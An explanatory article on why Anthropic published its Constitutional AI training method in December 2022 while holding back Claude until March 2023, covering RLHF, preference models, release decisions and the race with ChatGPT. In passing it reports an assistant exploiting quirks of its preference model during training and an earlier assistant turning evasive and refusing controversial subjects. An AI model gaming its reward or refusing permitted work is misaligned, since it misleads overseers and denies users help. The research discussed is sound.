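# Why Anthropic Published Constitutional AI While Holding Back Claude

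## Background: Anthropic, chatbot training and the worry about helping rivals

Constitutional AI is a method for training a chatbot to turn down harmful requests and explain why. It uses a short written list of principles and a model's own judgements in place of the human judgements used in earlier methods. Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence company, published the method on 15 December 2022. By then it had trained its own chatbot, Claude, and was withholding it from the public. It released Claude on 14 March 2023, six days after stating which kinds of research it publishes and which it keeps private.

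Anthropic's decisions to publish Constitutional AI and hold back Claude seem at first to conflict. Worry about speeding up rivals would be a reason to keep a useful training method private, and a wish to share safety work would be a reason to let people see the results. Anthropic has given reasons for each decision, but how the two fit together is largely a matter of inference. That inference depends on how a laboratory turns a language model into a chatbot and what a competitor can take from a published paper.

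### Anthropic and its case for large models

Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, founded Anthropic in 2021 with several former colleagues from OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. The siblings still led Anthropic in 2026, when Fortune (2026) put its value at $965 billion. At OpenAI, members of the founding team had worked out "scaling laws", which describe how models improve predictably as they get larger and are trained on more data. They had also led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model. This work led them to expect very rapid progress, and they did not think anyone knew how to make a very powerful system behave well.

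Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why people with that worry would build large models themselves. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human ability, which makes them hard to study in smaller ones. Some safety methods, including Constitutional AI, work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change as models grow, because they are concerned with models that do not exist yet. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, the evidence will probably have to come from large models. Anthropic thinks renting access to another company's system would not be enough, because looking inside a model or retraining it requires having developed it in house. Anthropic admits that the trade-off is difficult, because safety research that needs powerful models may speed up the arrival of dangerous ones.

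Anthropic had some evidence of its own for the point about size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave models of different sizes the same training in good behaviour. Models below about ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did worse on standard language tests afterwards. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion, did better than before on tests without worked examples and about as well as before on tests with them. A team confined to small models would have concluded that training in good behaviour reduces ability. Still, 52 billion parameters was well short of GPT-3's 175 billion, so the result supports working with large models, but not obviously with the largest.

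Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argued in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that many neglected safety problems can be studied without advancing capabilities, and that safety researchers could let the rest of the field build stronger models and study those afterwards. Anthropic's argument that it needed to develop models in house partly answers this objection. The disagreement also narrows if a laboratory trains a large model and does not release it, roughly as Anthropic did with Claude in 2022, because it can then study the model without giving competitors much.

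### How a language model becomes an assistant

A language model is a neural network that engineers first train to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous quantity of text. During this stage, called pretraining, they adjust its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well. The resulting model has absorbed a lot of information but is a poor assistant. Given a question, it may continue with three more questions, as a web page might. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attributed this to the training objective, because predicting the next piece of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks.

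Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual remedy. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to writing summaries. In March 2022 OpenAI published a paper that applied it to general-purpose assistants, and Anthropic published one in April.

The training relies on people comparing answers. At Anthropic, hired workers chatted with a model that offered two replies at every turn. When asking for help, they picked the more helpful and honest reply and continued the conversation from it. In separate sessions, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply so that training could steer the model away from it. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Before this step, OpenAI had contractors write good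 answers by hand and trained GPT-3 to imitate them.

Nobody can have a person judge every answer a model produces during training, so the comparisons go into building a stand-in, the preference model. This is a language model retrained to read a conversation and put out a single number. Only differences between scores carry meaning. If answer A scores Δ points higher than answer B, the predicted chance that a person would prefer A is

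P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

Equal scores therefore mean an even chance, a one-point lead means about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead means about 88 per cent.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The assistant writes answers to a large stock of prompts, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the assistant's weights towards the kind of answer that scores well. Pushed too hard, this produces text that suits the preference model and no one else, so the reward also contains a small penalty for straying from the starting point:

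reward = preference score − λ · D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the assistant in training, π₀ is the same assistant before training began, and D_KL measures how much the probabilities the two give to pieces of text differ. Anthropic set λ, the weight of the penalty, to 0.001.

Bai and colleagues tested how far a preference model can be trusted as a stand-in for human judgement. They split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, then trained an assistant against one model and scored its answers with both. The two sets of scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the preference model used in training gave higher scores than the independent one, which means the assistant had begun to exploit the first model's quirks. One way to push this limit back was to collect more human judgements, so for about five weeks the team gave its workers a new assistant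 roughly every week and retrained on the new comparisons.

### Why human labels are slow and costly

The method relies repeatedly on people, and organising them takes work. Anthropic recruited workers through Mechanical Turk and Upwork, two online marketplaces for paid tasks. It read samples of their conversations to find good writers, and kept in touch with the best of them through Slack and email. When a slower model reduced what workers could earn, Anthropic raised their pay. It also had to warn them that they might see upsetting material. OpenAI hired a team of 40 contractors based on a screening test.

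The resulting labels are noisy. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with their workers only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Human preference labels also go out of date when the laboratory changes its objective. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) give an example from their earlier assistant in *Constitutional AI*. Workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful questions, so the assistant learned to be evasive. It often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and after one objectionable question it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of labels, and a new objective means collecting new ones. Constitutional AI avoids this for harmlessness, though not for helpfulness, by having a model compare replies using about ten written principles. Changing the objective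 then mostly means editing the list. That appeals to safety researchers, and it would appeal just as much to any company selling a chatbot.

### Capability externalities

A capability externality is the contribution that safety research makes to more powerful AI in general, whether at the laboratory that did the research or at others that learn of it. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who call these "capabilities externalities", contrast two cases. A researcher may raise a model's score on some measure of safety without changing its general ability. If both rise, it is unclear whether the world is safer on balance, because a more able model can do more harm as well as more good. Hendrycks and Mazeika asked safety researchers to measure both effects and report them side by side, but did not claim that capabilities are bad in themselves.

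RLHF is the standard example, and Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Anthropic's paper among their cases. They observe that training a model on what users prefer tends to make it more capable, since users prefer smarter models. But RLHF began as safety research. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, explained his reasons for doing so in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). In his view, the simplest plausible ways of making AI safe have people evaluate what a system does and train it on the evaluations. He wanted to get the basic version working so that researchers could move on to its deeper failures. Dario Amodei, his manager at the time, persuaded him to use real human feedback from the start instead of a simulated substitute.

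RLHF also produced a much better product. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When the two models were the same size, people preferred the tuned one about 85 per cent of the time. Bai and colleagues reported that their training made models already specialised in code better at programming, and remarked that such models would be easier to use and deploy. Anthropic later acknowledged that RLHF "also generates economic value" but maintained that it was still safety research.

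The size of the externality is much harder to estimate. Christiano thought it was small. He argued that RLHF mattered little commercially at that point, that other techniques did nearly as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it had a chat window anyone could use. In a later footnote, he guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. Others in the AI safety community think RLHF made ChatGPT commercially viable and was partly responsible for the rush of investment that followed. The published comparisons cannot settle the matter. They measure which answers people prefer, not revenue, and OpenAI's tuned models also learned from handwritten demonstrations, so reinforcement learning cannot explain all of the improvement. Still, the direction of the effect seems clear enough, and that was already a reason for a laboratory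 to hesitate before publishing.

### What a laboratory can release

"Publishing" and "withholding" are loose words here, because a laboratory has at least four different things it might hand over.

It can describe a method in writing. A reader who wants to use it still needs a pretrained model, a lot of computing power and people who can make reinforcement learning behave, which Bai and colleagues describe as a matter of many tweaks that only experiment reveals. A paper of this kind therefore helps most the companies that already have everything else, and those are the closest rivals. (Secrecy has its own leaks. Amanda Askell worked on InstructGPT, the subject of OpenAI's paper, before she moved to Anthropic, where she co-wrote both of its 2022 papers.)

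A laboratory can release data and prompts, which saves others the work of collecting or devising them. Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons with the April paper and promised to release the harmlessness ones. With the December paper, it posted prompts and principles. In April, Bai and colleagues argued that laboratories should share such data openly and keep it separate from commercial data, because safety overall might suffer if companies used it to shut out competitors. They acknowledged that language models could do harm but saw no such objection to releasing alignment data. That is somewhat at odds with their warning in the same paper that anyone able to train a model to be harmless can flip the sign and train it to be harmful.

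When a company offers access to a model, users send text and receive answers through a website or an interface for programmers. The company keeps the model on its own computers and can filter requests, charge for them or end the service. Outsiders can learn what the model can do and collect its answers to train another one, but they cannot examine its workings.

Finally, anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model without permission and train the safety behaviour out of it. A company can end access to a model by closing its website, but not once others have downloaded the weights.

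Publishing a training method, giving the public access to a model and releasing its weights are separate decisions. Anthropic published the Constitutional AI method, along with prompts and principles, but held back Claude's weights and public access to the model.

### Timeline, April 2022 to March 2023

- April 2022: Bai and colleagues published Anthropic's paper on RLHF.
- Spring or summer 2022: Anthropic trained the first version of Claude and did not release it. Anthropic dates the training to the spring; other accounts have it finishing in the summer.
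- 30 November 2022: OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public.
- 15 December 2022: Bai and colleagues published the Constitutional AI paper.
- 8 March 2023: Anthropic published its core views on AI safety, including its policy on which research to publish.
- 14 March 2023: Anthropic released Claude.

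## The model held back: Claude from 2022 to March 2023

Anthropic kept the first version of Claude from the public for between six months and a year. The range is wide because accounts differ on when the company finished the model. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained Claude in the spring of 2022. Perrigo wrote in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, that training ended that summer, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both may be right, because turning a language model into an assistant takes further training. Anthropic could have been dating the underlying model and Perrigo the finished chatbot, though neither says so. Anthropic's lead over ChatGPT was six months or more by its own date and about three months by Perrigo's.

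Anthropic had roughly 50 employees at the time, and they used Claude for research and tested it internally. On 8 March 2023 the company wrote that it had already "begun deploying" the model, so some outsiders probably had access before the public release six days later. In that statement, Anthropic did not say who they were or when deployment began.

More people had heard of Claude than could use it. Rumours had reached OpenAI by mid-November 2022. Someone anonymously posted a plea, *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*, on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Several of Anthropic's first employees and funders had ties to the movement. The author later deleted most of the post. One commenter doubted that the plea was needed, since people at Anthropic were probably already weighing the same considerations. Another thought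 that many newcomers to AI safety liked Anthropic by default because of its ties to effective altruism, and that something should make them think harder about the company.

Anthropic was also cautious about showing the model, and wrote that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities even when it published nothing. A demonstration proves that such a model can be built, and rivals and investors can act on that knowledge even if they can't use the model themselves.

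### The reasons Anthropic has given

The table below lists three explanations. Anthropic gave the first in March 2023, as it was bringing Claude to market. The other two are recollections by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He gave one to Perrigo in May 2024 and the other in February 2026 on a podcast hosted by Nikhil Kamath, which the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported.

| Date | Source | Why Anthropic held Claude back | Why it released Claude, or how Amodei judged the decision later |
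|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Anthropic | It gave safety research priority over public deployment | The gap between Claude and the public state of the art had become smaller |
| May 2024 | Amodei, in Perrigo | He worried about the consequences, wanted more internal safety testing and hoped to avoid triggering a race | He suspected it was the right decision, but "it's not totally clear-cut" |
| February 2026 | Amodei, in NDTV | He feared an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely | Another company had started the race, and the world had probably gained a few months |

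The public state of the art here means the most capable systems that outsiders could use or see demonstrated.

These explanations are compatible but differ in emphasis. In 2023 Anthropic wrote mostly about what it wanted to do with the model, while by 2026 Amodei was talking about how other companies would have responded to it. Anthropic had already warned in the same 2023 document that rapid progress could set off competitive races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems, but it did not connect that warning there to Claude or the delay in releasing it.

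Anthropic's condition for releasing the model supports the guess, because it concerned the gap between Claude and what the public already had, not Claude's test results. If Anthropic had mainly been waiting for safety tests, one would expect it to release Claude once the results were good enough. The gap matters if the fear is that an impressive new product will set competitors racing, because a second chatbot much like ChatGPT would surprise nobody. It also matters for misuse, since a release adds little danger when people can already get something similar. The 2023 statement therefore fits both the arms race and the fear of consequences that Amodei described later. It gives less support to safety testing as the deciding factor, and none of the three accounts mentions a test that Claude had to pass.

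Giving priority to safety research would have been a sensible reason to delay even if no other company had been watching. A company of 50 people that launches a popular product has to keep it running, answer its customers and deal with abuse, which takes staff away from research. Of the three reasons, this is also the closest in time to the decision.

Amodei has an obvious interest in how people remember the decision to hold Claude back, because a story in which a company gives up a fortune for safety is good for its reputation. On Kamath's podcast he brought up the decision alongside other stands that he said had lost Anthropic goodwill, such as its support for chip policies that angered its own suppliers. Anthropic also had an interest in 2023, but it wrote only two sentences about the decision and did not mention any sacrifice. Perrigo's account needs some care too, because he describes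 the safety testing and the fear of consequences in his own narration and quotes Amodei mainly for his cautious verdict on the decision.

No published rule governed when Anthropic released Claude. In March 2023 the company was still planning to make commitments, which outsiders could check, to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. It later adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Perrigo describes as a pledge not to release models above certain capability levels until sufficiently robust safety measures exist. Such a pledge ties release to Anthropic's own precautions, whereas in 2022 and 2023, by its own account, the company had based release at least partly on what others had already released.

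### Why release it in March 2023

Anthropic released Claude fifteen weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In NDTV's report, Amodei makes the link between the two releases sound almost automatic, because once someone else had released a chatbot, the arms race was on and Anthropic could release its own. That explains why the company stopped holding back, but not why it took another fifteen weeks. Anthropic may have needed time to turn a research model into a product, wanted to see competitors close more of the gap, or still been finishing the tests that Perrigo mentions. The Constitutional AI paper came out near the start of this interval, so the method was public for three months before the model was.

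Anthropic also argued more generally against waiting too long, because excessive caution could leave the most safety-conscious researchers working only on systems far behind the frontier and slow research it thought vital. It added that safety research was not enough, because an organisation also has to learn to put the latest safety methods into real systems quickly. A company that never releases anything will find that hard to learn.

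Anthropic also had a commercial reason to release Claude. Once ChatGPT was out, holding Claude back could no longer prevent a chatbot race, and each month of delay let OpenAI sign up more users. A company that cared only about safety and one that cared only about money would both have had grounds to release in early 2023, so the timing is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. Its conduct before ChatGPT is better evidence, because safety then favored holding Claude back while profit favored releasing it.

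### Did Anthropic promise to release only second-best models?

Some people who spoke to Amodei came away believing that Anthropic had a stricter policy than the one it published. As they understood it, the company would build frontier models for its own research but release a model only after someone else had released one at least as good.

The most detailed account comes from an essayist who writes under the name Gwern. After Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, he disclosed that he had discussed the company's plans with Amodei at some length in late October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would invest heavily in large models but wait for a competitor to advance what was publicly available before catching up, so that it could stay relevant without driving the race. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had already described a similar understanding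 in an online comment that later disappeared. A critic of the company has since reported that Nishad Singh, an executive at the cryptocurrency firm FTX, had the same impression. FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic.

All of this rests on people's memories of private conversations. Gwern's account is first-hand and gives a date, but he wrote it down more than a year later. Moskovitz's is known through people who read it, and the critic does not quote Singh directly. Nobody has produced a document in which Anthropic makes the promise. Amodei came closest to making it publicly on a podcast by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. He said that Anthropic should not race ahead, build models far bigger than everyone else's or stir up excitement about the latest advances, and that it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". That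 describes an attitude towards racing but leaves open what Anthropic would do if it got ahead.

Several employees, however, told another critic that not advancing the frontier had never been an explicit commitment, and one described it as closer to the company's de facto priorities at the time. Another employee wrote that, before joining, they had understood the strategy more loosely, as thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety research.

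Critics also point to a leaked investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. They ask how Anthropic could tell investors this while telling others that it would stay in second place. Gwern answered that the two are compatible, because a company can train the best model and not release it. That is possible, but investors generally make money from what a company sells, and as others in the argument pointed out, it is hard to believe that anyone would invest billions of dollars on those terms.

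Anthropic's behaviour in 2022 and 2023 fits the alleged policy. It waited for ChatGPT before releasing Claude, and Gwern judged its next model, Claude 2, to be substantially weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. But a company that had simply fallen behind would have looked much the same from outside. The March 2023 statement also allows more than a rule of staying second-best would. Anthropic wrote that the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was *smaller*, which on a natural reading means that Claude was still somewhat ahead. At least one reader noticed this at the time and wondered whether he had misunderstood. Whatever the policy was, it did not last. According to Perrigo, Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable publicly available system when it came out.

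The dispute over a broken promise mostly concerns 2024 and later. The date of Gwern's conversation is what matters for the 2022 decision. If Gwern remembers it correctly, Amodei was already describing a plan to let others go first a month before ChatGPT was released. That makes it less likely that Amodei invented the arms-race explanation afterwards to make a missed opportunity look better.

### Word of Claude and the launch of ChatGPT

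In an online discussion of the March 2023 statement, one participant claimed that word of Claude's capabilities had leaked to OpenAI employees, even though Anthropic had not yet released the model. The participant guessed that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in substantial part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. They were only about 30 per cent confident in this, but called it their best guess because there were many other possible explanations.

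Another participant replied that OpenAI might well have felt such pressure, but that Anthropic still deserved credit for restraint. This participant ranked a laboratory's options by how much they speed up AI development. From best to worst, they were building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors find out about, promoting it with public demonstrations, and both promoting and selling it. The participant placed Anthropic in the middle and said that OpenAI had chosen the worst option itself, adding that without ChatGPT the wave of excitement might not have come for some time. The first participant accepted the ranking but did not want to praise a company merely for avoiding the worst options.

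In June 2026, Reuters published *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, a report on the rivalry between the companies that makes the guess considerably more plausible. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then told staff to rush out a chatbot of their own. One of the four recalled a sudden demand to ship it within two weeks. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

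According to the same people, some OpenAI employees were already working on a "super-assistant" built on the company's models before the rumours arrived, and John Schulman, one of its co-founders, was separately working on a chat interface. They said officials had at one point considered launching the assistant in March 2023, together with GPT-4. If this is right, the 2023 guess was too strong in one respect, because OpenAI already had the idea of a chatbot and the rumours affected when it released one.

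Four people gave Reuters the same outline, with specific dates, though they spoke anonymously and more than three years later, when both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and were openly hostile to each other. Other accounts of the launch are consistent with it. Willison (2025), who writes a blog about software and language models, quotes a February 2023 Forbes article saying that OpenAI nearly did not release ChatGPT. Greg Brockman, its president, told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it". If the company's leaders thought so little of the product, something had to change their minds in November, and news of a competitor would have been enough. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, a short digest, gives Altman two motives, beating competitors and seeing how people would use the system, and reports that some staff doubted it was ready.

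The rumours about Claude probably hastened ChatGPT's release, but it is harder to say how much they mattered compared with Altman's wish to learn from real users.

### How much time the delay bought

Amodei estimated that the world gained a few months because Anthropic did not release Claude early. According to Perrigo's account, Anthropic finished the model around the end of August 2022. If it had released Claude then, and Claude had caused the same frenzy that ChatGPT did, the race would have started about three months sooner, so by this comparison Amodei's estimate is reasonable.

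Holding Claude back looks different when compared with a world in which OpenAI never heard of Claude. On the schedule that OpenAI officials had considered, OpenAI's assistant would have come out in March 2023, three to four months later than ChatGPT did. By building Claude and failing to keep it secret, Anthropic may therefore have brought the race forward by about as much as it had delayed it by waiting. This rough estimate rests on two uncertain dates, and OpenAI might have changed its schedule for some other reason. Amodei and his critics can both be right because he compares holding Claude back with releasing it, while they compare it with never building it or keeping it completely secret.

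Even the first comparison is uncertain. Claude would have come from a small, little-known company, and OpenAI's staff did not foresee how popular ChatGPT would be, so an early release of Claude might have gone largely unnoticed outside the industry. Amodei has also said that a couple of other companies could already see in 2022 how powerful such models were. A demonstration would have taught those companies little, although investors and the public might still have learned a lot from it. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that Google's reaction to the events of that winter might matter ten times more than anything else. If so, the effect of an early release depends mostly on when Google would have felt threatened, and a quiet release by a start-up might not have threatened it.

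Amodei compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory. In the usual story, two prisoners each decide whether to betray the other or stay silent. For two laboratories that each decide whether to release a chatbot or wait, the outcomes for either one, from best to worst, are:

release alone > both wait > both release > wait alone

Each laboratory does better by releasing, whatever the other does. If the other waits, releasing alone beats waiting together, and if the other releases, joining it beats being left behind. But if both follow this reasoning, both release, which each likes less than both waiting. From the end of November 2022 until mid-March 2023, Anthropic was in the lowest-ranked position, waiting after the other laboratory had released.

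In this model, one laboratory's patience gives the other no reason to wait. Events at OpenAI were reportedly even less favourable to restraint, because the rumours were about a chatbot that Anthropic was working on, and nothing in the Reuters account indicates that Altman knew Anthropic meant to hold it back. He seems to have hurried to beat a launch that Anthropic was not planning. If Anthropic had announced that it would wait, OpenAI might have felt less pressure, but the announcement would also have confirmed that Claude existed and was good enough to be worth withholding. Amodei told Perrigo that he wanted to change the incentives so that laboratories no longer face the dilemma, which amounts to admitting that restraint by one company would not solve it.

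### What the delay cost Anthropic

Perrigo wrote that the decision likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei has said that it probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. Kahn (2025) reported in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that OpenAI had 800 million weekly users, while news accounts put Claude's individual users in the tens of millions. According to Reuters, Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI.

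It is less clear how much the delay contributed to Anthropic's loss of the consumer market. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it had a chat window anyone could use, and if he is right, being first with one was a large advantage. But Anthropic would have had to build that window, pay for the computers behind it and keep it running for millions of people with a staff of about 50. It has also done very well selling programmers and businesses direct access to its models. Kahn reported that, according to figures the companies gave investors in the summer of 2025, Anthropic made $3.1 billion from these sales and OpenAI made $2.9 billion. Amodei told him that he preferred business customers anyway, because companies that serve consumers tend to make their money from attention and so have a reason to make their products addictive. It is unclear whether he formed that preference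 before or after Anthropic lost the consumer market.

Outsiders have treated the cost as evidence of sincerity. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, made this argument in a 2023 paper she co-wrote about how AI companies can signal their commitment to safety through costly words and actions. She contrasted Anthropic's delay with OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT, which she believed had spurred frantic corner-cutting elsewhere. The argument has some merit, because a company that gives up money for a principle is more believable than one that only states it. But the strength of this evidence depends on how much Anthropic expected to lose when it decided, and the billions are visible mostly in hindsight. Perrigo wrote that Amodei knew a release could bring fame and fortune, but OpenAI's leaders, who had a similar product and knew the market as well as anyone, expected far less from theirs.

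Holding Claude back also helped Anthropic's reputation. Perrigo found that many people in AI safety saw the decision as a sign that the company put safety before money and acclaim, and considered Amodei more credible than other executives who issued the same warnings. That reputation is useful to Anthropic because it recruits from the same small community and, in its early years, raised money there too.

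## The method published: what the December 2022 paper disclosed

Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* three months before releasing Claude and two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The paper's 51 authors, about as many people as the company employed, include Dario Amodei. In it, Bai and colleagues explain how to train an assistant to turn down harmful requests without having people label any answers as harmful.

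Training starts from a helpful-only model, an assistant that follows instructions but has not learned to refuse harmful ones. Anthropic trained its helpful-only model with RLHF, using only people's judgements of helpfulness. A supervised stage then teaches a model to imitate corrected answers, and a reinforcement learning stage improves it by scoring the answers it writes.

### The supervised stage: answer, critique and revision

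In Bai and colleagues' example, someone asks the helpful-only model for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model agrees and recommends an invented app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers' program then asks the model to identify how its last answer was harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. The model writes that hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. The program next asks it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new answer strongly advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble. Finally, the program joins the original question to the new answer and drops everything in between, leaving what looks like an ordinary conversation in which the assistant behaved well from the start.

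Because this conversation has the same form as the original, the model can critique and revise it again. The team ran four rounds for every prompt and drew one of 16 principles at random each time. At this stage a principle is a pair of instructions, one for a critique and one for a revision. Many of the 16 are near-duplicates about harm in general. Others are narrower, covering topics such as misogyny, criminal advice or suitability for children, and one is about whether the answer sounds like something a sensitive friend or therapist might say. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the team put a few worked examples in front of each request.

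Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model, meaning they continued its training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. They trained it to imitate the revised answers from all four rounds, and mixed in the helpful-only model's answers to ordinary requests to keep it useful.

The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and later ones made smaller improvements. A preference model trained on human judgements scored each successive revision higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness, as expected when the user has asked for something harmful.

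The critiques were less impressive. In an example about stealing from a grocery store, the first critique objects to the practical advice on shoplifting, and the revision suggests food banks instead. The second critique calls the new answer perfect. The third calls for a stronger condemnation, and the fourth says that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children. Bai and colleagues found that critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. When they skipped critiques and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse but large ones did about as well. They kept the critiques anyway because this might make the model's reasoning more transparent. That reason is weak if a large model revises well after a bad critique, because the critique then explains little about why the revision improved.

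### The reinforcement learning stage: a model compares answers

Next, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. In the wifi case, one answer might refuse and explain the law, while the other might refuse but give a hint about guessing passwords. A separate feedback model, usually an ordinary pretrained language model, received the conversation, the two answers marked A and B, and a principle for choosing between them. The team drew this principle at random from another set of 16. One was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say", and another named Martin Luther King Jr. and Mahatma Gandhi as examples to follow.

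The question stopped just before the point where the feedback model would write A or B. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the team could read off the probabilities of the two letters and rescale them to add up to one:

label for A = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the label for A is 0.75. This soft label preserves the model's doubt, whereas a hard label would give A a 1 and B a 0. Soft labels worked much better, and Bai and colleagues suspected this was because the feedback model's probabilities were already fairly well calibrated. When a calibrated model is 75 per cent confident, it is right about 75 per cent of the time.

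The formula that turns a preference model's scores into probabilities helps explain the difference. The model matches a label of 75 per cent when it scores A about 1.1 points above B, so training does not push the scores further apart. A hard label sets the target at 100 per cent, which no finite gap in scores can produce, so training keeps widening the gap even when the two answers are almost equally good.

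The team also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used the helpful-only model as the judge, because it was better at written reasoning, and told it to think step by step. The judge usually stated its preferred option at the end of its reasoning, before it gave the letter of its answer, so the probabilities for the letters were near 0 or 1 even when the choice was close.

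To correct for this, Bai and colleagues clamped the labels, moving any value outside a chosen range to the nearest end of it. A range of 20 to 80 per cent improved results slightly, and 40 to 60 per cent improved them more, so they used the narrower range. A judgement of 98 per cent became 60, and one of 2 per cent became 40. A label of 60 per cent corresponds to a lead of only about 0.4 points, so clamping kept the judge's choice but removed nearly all of its overconfidence. Without clamping, the assistants learned to give more extreme answers.

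From here the procedure is the same as in RLHF. The team trained a preference model on a mix of AI comparisons for harmlessness and human comparisons for helpfulness, then trained the assistant to write answers that the preference model scored highly. They started with the model from the supervised stage because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes shows. A model that nearly always helps with hacking would take a long time to produce a good refusal.

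### How much people still contributed

The table shows where the training material came from. Red-team prompts are requests or conversations meant to draw out harmful answers.

| Material | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Requests for help in the supervised stage | 135,296 | 0 |
| Revised answers, four for each red-team prompt | 0 | 731,324 |
| Comparisons of harmlessness | 0 | 182,831 |
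| Comparisons of helpfulness | 135,296 | 0 |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | 0 | 965,442 |

The feedback model made one harmlessness comparison for each red-team prompt, 182,831 in all. With the helpfulness comparisons added, the preference model learned from 318,127 labels. AI supplied about 57 per cent of them and people supplied the rest.

The abstract describes the list of principles as the only human oversight. That is true of the harmlessness labels, but people also provided every helpfulness label, nearly a quarter of the red-team prompts and the worked examples that guided the models. Bai and colleagues expected that a later version could also do without human helpfulness labels, but did not try it.

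Even so, the method saved a lot of human labeling. The feedback model made more than four times as many harmlessness comparisons as Anthropic's workers had made for the April paper.

### What the 52-billion-parameter models achieved

The method can only work if a language model can tell a harmful answer from a harmless one, so Bai and colleagues tested this separately. Their colleagues had earlier written and ranked 221 pairs of answers. Models now picked the better answer well over 90 per cent of the time, so the team wrote 217 harder pairs, mostly about subtler kinds of harm. On the combined set, the larger models judged considerably better when they wrote out their reasoning. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would judge about as well as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. A laboratory with a weaker model would get less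 accurate judgements, which limits who can benefit from the method.

Bai and colleagues trained assistants of several sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with two at a time and chose the better reply at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 versions of the assistants from different points in training. The team converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

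The workers rated the assistants from the full method as significantly more harmless than those trained with human feedback, with little loss of helpfulness. Chain-of-thought labels made an assistant slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. The model from the supervised stage alone was more harmless than the helpful-only model but less harmless than an assistant trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so most of the success depends on the reinforcement learning stage. The abstract describes the assistant as harmless, while the introduction more carefully calls it "relatively harmless".

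The comparison with human feedback is not entirely fair, because Anthropic had changed its instructions to workers. The workers behind the human harmlessness labels had rewarded evasion, but for the new tests Anthropic told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The assistant trained on human feedback therefore lost points for the evasiveness it had learned. Its harmlessness rating fell late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspected growing evasiveness was the cause. Anthropic also used different workers for the new tests, recruited through a company called Surge AI.

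Bai and colleagues disclosed all this and named the new instruction as a likely reason their scores differed from those in the April paper. But the new instruction meant that the experiment changed both who supplied the labels and what the labels rewarded. A cleaner test would have trained another assistant on new human labels collected under the new instruction. Without that test, the results support the claim that AI labels can replace human labels for harmlessness, but not the stronger claim that AI labels are better.

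Another measurement avoids part of the problem. In an earlier project, workers had tried to get a model to say something harmful and rated their success from 0 to 4. The team trained a model to predict these ratings. On 64 selected prompts, with 256 answers to each, the helpful-only assistant became more harmful as training went on. The assistants trained with AI feedback became less harmful, but so did the one trained with human feedback. Bai and colleagues warned that raters may use such a scale differently.

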